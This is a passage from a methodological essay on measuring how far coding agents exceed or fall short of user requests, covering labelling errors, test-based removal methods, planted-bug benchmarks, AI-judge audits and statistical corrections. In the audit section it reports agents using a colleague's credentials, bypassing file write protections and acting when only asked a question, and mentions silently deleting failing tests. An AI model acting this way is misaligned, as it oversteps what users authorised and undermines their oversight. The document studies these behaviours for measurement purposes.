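With equal error rates, the gap between A and B shrinks from 20 points to 12, but A still has the higher share. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in medical trials, where equal mislabelling in both groups makes a treatment look less effective than it is. In the last row, reviewers delete a lot of B's code because it is faulty, and half of B's other edits are wrongly counted as corrections of overreach. This makes B appear worse than A, even though A's true share is higher.

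Even random errors aren't always this harmless. They reliably weaken a result only in simple analyses, and systematic errors can push it in any direction, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). One of their examples uses a classifier that detects toxic online comments with 92% accuracy but flags comments that mention race or ethnicity too often. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the classifier's labels were used, but there was no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity when human labels were used.

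Some evidence suggests that agents may make similar errors. Liang and colleagues found that developers made much the same mix of edits to completions by 20 models. But those developers all used the same editor extension, while coding agents differ in how and where people correct them. Peralta and colleagues found almost no visible corrections to Codex's work, and the few they found may be unlike any that its users made in private.

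Errors can also depend on the project. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed. Only 8.3% of the repositories in AIDev's detailed subset had pull requests from more than one agent. Comparing two agents across the whole subset therefore means comparing two largely separate sets of projects, whose reviewers have different ideas of what is surplus.

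Which model looks most prone to overreach would also depend on the mix of tasks. Of the three models that Lim and Neo tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed file protections, and Kimi K3 most often acted on questions.

Finally, the labelling method can favour one side. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* first counted a block of code as needed if the task's tests failed without it. By that standard, 88.7% of agents' code was needed on average, compared with 86.4% of developers' code. The researchers then also counted a block as needed if the developers' fix behaved like the program with the block rather than without it. The figures rose to 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers, putting developers ahead. The second standard favours developers almost by definition, because it compares their code with itself. The first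 may be unfair to them, because it ignores anything they did that the tests don't cover.

Using a language model to label the edits doesn't avoid the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that different models make different systematic errors, so the choice of model can change a study's conclusions. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), this can happen even when the labels are highly accurate and agree well with human labels.

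### Comparisons that tolerate ambiguity

Some questions don't require knowing why a reviewer made an edit. A company that wants to know how much of an agent's code its reviewers throw away can use the undo rate as it is, whether the code was surplus, faulty or just not to their taste.

For questions about scope, the safest comparison is probably one agent before and after a change to its instructions, in the same repositories. If the error rates stay the same, then:

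```
observed change = true change × (hit rate − false alarm rate)
```

With the earlier hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 20%, a true fall of 20 points would appear as a fall of 12. The count understates the improvement but shows the correct direction, as long as the hit rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

However, the error rates may change. An instruction to keep changes small could lead the agent to write code with fewer faults. Reviewers would then delete fewer faults, and the count would wrongly include part of that improvement as a fall in overreach. New instructions can also change what counts as overreach. If they tell the agent to write tests for every change, tests that might once have been surplus become requested work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given explicit limits may match its actions to the wording instead of working out what the user would want. Overreach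 might then fall only for the actions named in the instructions.

The merged pull requests must also be comparable before and after. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Arabat and Sayagh in which adding an instruction file for agents raised the share of pull requests merged in some projects and lowered it in others. If a project starts merging pull requests it would once have rejected as excessive, reviewers may delete more code even though the agent hasn't changed.

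A before-and-after study also needs similar repositories whose instructions stayed the same. In *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail*, Craig, Barlog and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the "after" period can be on its own. They searched 308 projects for tests, guards, documentation and fixes that followed a major structural change, expecting these to reveal work the change had left undone. Files of these kinds made up a median of 86% of the files changed afterwards, but also 84% of those changed before and 87% of those changed after unrelated commits. Two people examined 100 of the cases and agreed in only 3 that the structural change had left work for later.

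Replaying old tasks avoids several of these problems. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) studied how an instruction file affects agents' efficiency, using up to 15 merged pull requests from each of 10 repositories. Each task used the code from that time, so the tasks and projects didn't change along with the instructions. To study scope this way, reviewers would have to edit the agent's work from both conditions, ideally without knowing which was which. Lim and Neo made a similar comparison, but of actions instead of edits. After they added a rule against bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 did not.

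Comparing two agents can also work if they use the same repositories and types of task and the difference is large enough. Suppose a hand-checked sample suggests that both agents' hit rates are between 70% and 90% and their false alarm rates are between 10% and 30%. In the worst case, labelling errors alone could create a gap of 20 points between agents with the same true share of overreach. A gap of 30 points would mean that overreach accounted for more of the edits to one agent's work, while a gap of 10 points could come entirely from mislabelled edits.

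## Checking an edit's direction against the request

Researchers can check whether a piece of agent code was surplus by removing it and seeing what stops working. In the sign-up example, the page still shows its error message without the logging call, but not without the email check. Researchers can repeat this on thousands of pieces of code if each task comes with tests.

### Removing code and rerunning the tests

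The largest such experiment is in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, which introduces a method called Delta Residue Attribution. It covers only solved tasks, where the agent's final code passes the task's tests, and has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original code, noting which step last wrote each line. Drop the task if the result differs from what the agent submitted.
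2. Split the agent's change into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block.
3. Label each step that wrote a block by its purpose, such as debugging or fixing, using fixed rules and a language model.
4. Return one block to its base version, leave the rest of the change in place, and rerun the tests. If they fail, the agent's change needed that block. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

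The share of blocks that pass this test of need is the change's necessity:

```
necessity = blocks whose removal makes the tests fail / all blocks
```

If the email check and the logging call are separate blocks, the sign-up change has a necessity of 1/2. If they sit on adjacent lines, they form one block. The tests fail without that block, so the necessity is 1 even though half the code was surplus.

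The researchers applied the method to 7,660 solutions by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 932 for tasks from DeepSWE. They also graded the developers' own fixes for the same tasks. The main results cover only code blocks because SWE-bench can't show whether an agent's added tests were needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, agents scored slightly higher than developers, with a mean code necessity of 0.887 against 0.864. On DeepSWE the figures were 0.797 and 0.785. These are averages over whole changes, and a change with a single code block automatically scores 1, since removing the block leaves nothing. Half of the developers' SWE-bench fixes have only one block. When all blocks are pooled instead, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

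Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Only 154 of the agents' 3,987 unneeded blocks were left over from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its intended solution.

### What the tests leave out

The 33% for developers is a reason to be cautious about the method. Developers presumably had reasons for most of the code they wrote, even where the tests didn't check it. The gap is wider on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark in the study, where passing the tests required only about half of the developers' code.

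Suppose the request is to show an error when the email or password field is empty, but the only test submits an empty email. Removing the password check leaves the test passing, so the check counts as unneeded even though it was explicitly requested.

To catch such cases, the researchers added a stronger check. For each code block that the tests didn't need, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's full change, on the same change without the block, and on the developers' fix. If removing the block altered the results, they checked which version behaved more like the developers' fix.

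| How the developers' fix behaved | Agents' blocks | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the agent's full change | 1,263 | 35.5% | Needed |
| Like the change without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% | Unneeded |
| Like neither, or the evidence was mixed | 302 | 8.5% | Unneeded |
| The scripts found no difference | 408 | 11.5% | Unneeded |

Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. In more than a third of cases, the block did something that the developers had also chosen to do. The 44.6% where the agent added behaviour that the developers' fix lacked are the best candidates for overreach. Some of these may still be legitimate, since a request can have more than one good solution.

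The agents' lead over developers depends on which standard of need is used:

| A block is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it makes the program behave like the developers' fix | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The second standard favours developers. The third puts agents slightly ahead again, but it is useless for detecting overreach, because the unrequested logging call changes what the program does and would therefore count as needed.

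The paper reports that the share of developers' code blocks counted as unneeded falls from 33% to 3% under the second standard. The 3% seems to be an average over fixes, while the 33% pools all the blocks. If the blocks are pooled for the second standard too, 71 of 1,317 are unneeded, or about 5%. The drop is large either way, so code that a benchmark's tests don't need is often needed for the task.

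Nobody has yet checked whether reviewers would delete the blocks this method flags. The researchers prepared 80 blocks for people to label but had not collected any labels. Instead, they checked whether the agent's flagged code lay outside every function the developers had changed. It did for 43% of the flagged blocks, so the flag is related to straying from the developers' solution but is far from a direct measure of it.

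### Blocks that depend on each other

Testing one block at a time can also miss surplus code. Suppose the agent defines a `log_attempt` function in one file and calls it in another. Removing only the function makes the program crash, so the function appears necessary, even though removing both it and the call would do no harm.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by removing edits in groups. It first tries removing everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then everything the agent changed in one file, and finally each edit separately. It keeps a removal only if the tests still pass and the change gets shorter. The strictest version repeats each stage until nothing more can be removed, because removing one edit may make another removable.

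This shortened four agents' Linux kernel repairs by 17.9% to 32.9%. In one memory leak repair, only three of the 21 lines the agent had changed were necessary, and those three matched the human fix.

Mathai and colleagues attribute the surplus to abandoned attempts that the agent never cleaned up, which seems to conflict with the finding that debugging left almost nothing behind. The studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and they also classify the agent's work differently. A failed first attempt at a fix would count as a leftover in *TRIM* but as a fixing step in Delta Residue Attribution.

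Delta Residue Attribution is harder to use on ordinary pull requests, which don't come with a benchmark's hidden tests. Mathai and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tests that the agent had run during the repair. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* similarly removed code using only the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests. This method found 67% of the code that was unneeded under the stronger check, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the trimmed changes no longer solved the task. So if the project's tests still pass after a reviewer deletes something, that is weak evidence of overreach.

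A removal test can also help with extending edits. A researcher takes the reviewer's addition out of the merged version and tests the behaviour that the request describes. If that behaviour fails, the addition supplied or repaired something requested. Delta Residue Attribution is of little use for studying underreach, because it excludes every task that the agent failed to solve.

### Bugs with a known minimal fix

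Another approach is to create tasks whose smallest solution is known in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The minimal fix is to undo what was planted, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token.

They measured how much further each successful repair went:

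```
excess = distance(buggy code, model's repair) − distance(buggy code, minimal fix)
```

The distance is the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. If a model repairs one token in a 100-token function and adds 50 tokens of extra checks, the edit's distance is 51/150, or 0.34. The minimal fix has a distance of 1/100, so the excess is 0.33.

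In one task where a one-line change was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and both versions passed the same five tests. Solving tasks correctly didn't mean a model kept its changes small. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, solved 82.3% of the tasks, but its average excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

A large excess doesn't always mean unnecessary edits, because the model may have found another valid fix. In a blind check of 100 successful repairs with high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternatives in 17, and couldn't decide on four. Of the 96 decided cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits.

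Even the label "unnecessary" covers several kinds of change that a study of overreach should separate. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 530 high-excess repairs into categories that could overlap. The model found broad extra validation or fallbacks in 64.2%, additions such as plotting or reports in 23.6%, and a rewrite of how the function processes its data in 63.2%. Extra plotting is clearly overreach if nobody asked for it. A rewrite that does the same job is closer to a replacement, in this reference's terms.

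The wording of the request also affects these results. The standard prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and "complete" could reasonably mean adding missing checks. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of tasks solved rose by 2.3 percentage points. Some of the original excess may therefore have come from an unclear request.

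The benchmark has no separate label for underreach. If a function has two planted bugs and the model fixes only one, the repair fails the tests like any other wrong answer.

### Audits that judge actions against the request

A third approach directly compares an agent's actions with the user's request. Lim and Neo use continuation audits, which cut a recording of a real coding session partway through and let the model under test continue it. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, plays the user and supplies the results of the agent's commands. An AI judge then reads the whole session but scores only what happened after the cut.

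They ran 900 audits, combining 100 sessions, three models and the three scenarios: questions that ask for no change, a failed login with a colleague's credentials nearby, and a write-protected file that the task requires changing.

The judge's instructions define an agent's mandate as what a reasonable user would think they had authorised, given the literal request, any stated limits, any permission to go further, and approvals from earlier in the session. For each doubtful action, the judge checks whether the task required it, whether it would surprise a reasonable user, and whether it crossed a stated limit. The quality of the result doesn't affect the score, so an unauthorised rewrite is equally serious whether it is flawless or botched.

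Each audit gets a yes-or-no label for the behaviour in its scenario and two scores from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and one for the consequences. Fixing a typo in the same file and telling the user would score 3 for exceeding the mandate, while silently deleting failing tests would score 8.

The three models' average overeagerness scores were low, between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. The yes-or-no rates depended mostly on the scenario. Agents used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits, acted when the user had only asked a question in 6% to 31%, and tried to get around the file protection in 87% to 94%. The researchers designed these situations to tempt the agents, so the rates don't show how often agents overreach in everyday work.

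One annotator checked 30 audits without seeing the judge's verdicts, and could answer "can't tell". The annotator agreed with the judge on every decided case involving logins or locked files, but on only seven of ten involving questions. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the annotator didn't consider important. The written rules counted any file edit, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's labels. Only about 55% of the audits the judge flagged in the scenario involving questions would have counted by the annotator's reading.

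That disagreement is useful to people labelling review edits because it came from the definition rather than carelessness. The table compares what the three approaches can do.

| Approach | What the agent's work is compared with | Label | Can it show underreach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Residue Attribution | The task's tests, then the developers' fix | Each block is needed or unneeded | No, it covers only solved tasks |
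| Planted bugs | A known minimal fix | A score for excess editing | Not separately from other failures |
| Continuation audits | What the user authorised | Behaviour present or absent, and scores from 1 to 10 | No, the judge's instructions exclude it |

Only the audits use the request as the standard, but they examine newly staged behaviour rather than reviewers' changes. For real pull requests, someone has to read the request and the edit together.

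### Labelling real review edits

The following procedure combines parts of these studies. No one appears to have tried it on review edits.

The researcher first draws a random sample of edits by people, including those an agent typed on a person's instructions, from several projects and every agent in the study. The researcher takes only one edit from each pull request so that a single large review doesn't dominate the sample.

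For each edit, the raters need the request as it stood when the agent started work; the base, agent and merged versions of the code; and any review comment linked to the edit. They should know if the only description of the task is one the agent wrote after doing the work. They shouldn't see the agent's name or the direction the three-version rule assigned.

Showing raters this material in two stages probably helps. They first see the request with the base and agent versions, and note anything extra or missing. They then see the merged version and the comment. If they saw everything at once, they might assume the reviewer was right and look for a justification.

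The raters then answer two questions about each edit:

- Did it remove or reverse something that the request didn't call for?
- Did it supply something that the request called for and the agent left out?

Each question can be answered yes, no or cannot tell. Two separate questions work better than a choice between overreach and underreach because some edits correct both and many correct neither. Both answers would be yes for adding the missing condition in the earlier example of reminder emails, and no for repairing a bug in a requested feature.

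Before starting, the researcher has to write down rules for how broadly to read a request. These rules should cover whether a request includes tests, documentation and the project's conventions, and whether an edit to a comment counts. Otherwise, two careful raters could disagree for the same reason the annotator and the judge did in the audits.

Raters need a "cannot tell" option because many requests are short or missing, and forcing an answer would record guesses as data. The study can show how much these cases affect the result by counting them all as no, then all as yes. If raters answer yes to the first question for 80 of 200 edits, no for 90 and "cannot tell" for 30, the share that corrected overreach is between 40% and 55%.

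At least two people should label each edit independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Two AI models gave preliminary labels to the 80 blocks prepared for *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* and agreed on 72 of them, or 90%. Their kappa was only 0.63, because models giving the same mix of answers at random would have agreed on about 73%. If kappa for the human labels falls below 0.6, the plan is to enlarge the sample to 200 blocks and add a third annotator. This rule seems sensible for review edits too.

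An AI judge could then label thousands more edits. The researcher should split the human labels into two sets, using one to improve the judge's instructions and the other only to measure its errors. Testing the judge on the same edits used to improve its instructions will make it look more accurate than it is.

People should also label the edits before seeing the AI's answers. In the plan for the 80 blocks, the authors approve or overrule labels suggested by AI, which they acknowledge may influence them. Agreement between two AI models is no substitute for human labels, because both may make the same mistake.

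### Correcting the count for known errors

Once some edits have human labels, a researcher can estimate how often a faster method is wrong and adjust its totals. The faster method could be an AI judge or simply the rule that every undoing edit corrects overreach. Two rates describe its accuracy:

- Sensitivity, called the hit rate earlier, is the share of edits that really corrected overreach which the method counts as overreach.
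- Specificity is the share of all other edits that the method correctly leaves out. It equals 1 minus the false alarm rate.

The earlier formula gave the observed share that results from a known true share. Solving it for the true share gives:

```
true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests.

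Suppose that 60% of review edits are undoing edits, and that the rule has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 when checked against human labels. The corrected share is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 40%. If 40 of 100 edits really corrected overreach, the rule catches 36 of them and wrongly counts 24 of the other 60, so the observed total is 60. Someone relying on the raw count would wrongly conclude that most edits corrected overreach.

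The estimate of underreach needs a separate correction with its own error rates, because an edit that didn't fix overreach didn't necessarily fix underreach. It may have repaired a bug or reflected a preference.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates used to correct it are estimates. Suppose they come from 200 labelled edits, of which 80 corrected overreach. Even if the researcher had an unlimited number of unlabelled edits, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% would run from roughly 28% to 52%. If the 200 edits were a random sample of the same pull requests, the researcher could ignore the rule and report the human labels, with an interval of about 33% to 47%.

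The correction can therefore be worse than ignoring the automatic count. By Lee and colleagues' formula, sensitivity and specificity, if equal, must exceed about 85% for the corrected count to be more precise than the human labels alone. Even then, it is more precise only when the true share is close to half. None of the seven AI judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition.

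The correction is more useful when the labelled edits aren't representative of the rest. For example, a researcher might label edits from one period and want to estimate the share of overreach in later months. The human labels alone would give the share for the earlier period, but the correction can estimate the later share as long as the error rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

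The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out that case in its analysis. A method with 70% sensitivity and 30% specificity counts 70% of edits as overreach no matter how many actually are, so its total gives no information about the true number.

A sum slightly above 1 is also a problem, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. In the example, where the sum is 1.5, the corrected share would be 33% if the true specificity were 0.55 instead of 0.6, and 45% if it were 0.65. The formula can also produce impossible answers. With the same error rates, an observed share of 30% gives a corrected share of −20%, which means the sample was too small or the error rates don't apply to these edits.

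Comparing agents is riskier still, because a method may make different errors on each agent's work. In the earlier invented example, B's faulty code raised the method's false alarm rate, so B's observed share was higher than A's (62% against 56%) although its true share was lower. Correcting both shares with the error rates for A gives 60% for A and 70% for B, which widens the false gap. Correcting B's share with the error rates for B would have given the right answer, 40%.

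Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points, so even its lower end favored the wrong model.

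This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

A shared correction can produce a false gap between two models even when the judge's accuracy on them is not detectably different. This happened on mathematics questions, where the judge was better. The models' true scores were almost equal, but the shared correction produced a gap of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, testing whether they differ between the models, and making weaker claims when they are poor or unequal. For review edits, this means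 labelling a separate sample for each agent and distrusting small differences even when the error rates look similar.

The formula also depends on the human labels being correct. If raters read every request too narrowly, they will label useful tests and documentation as surplus, and the corrected share will contain the same error no matter how many edits they label.
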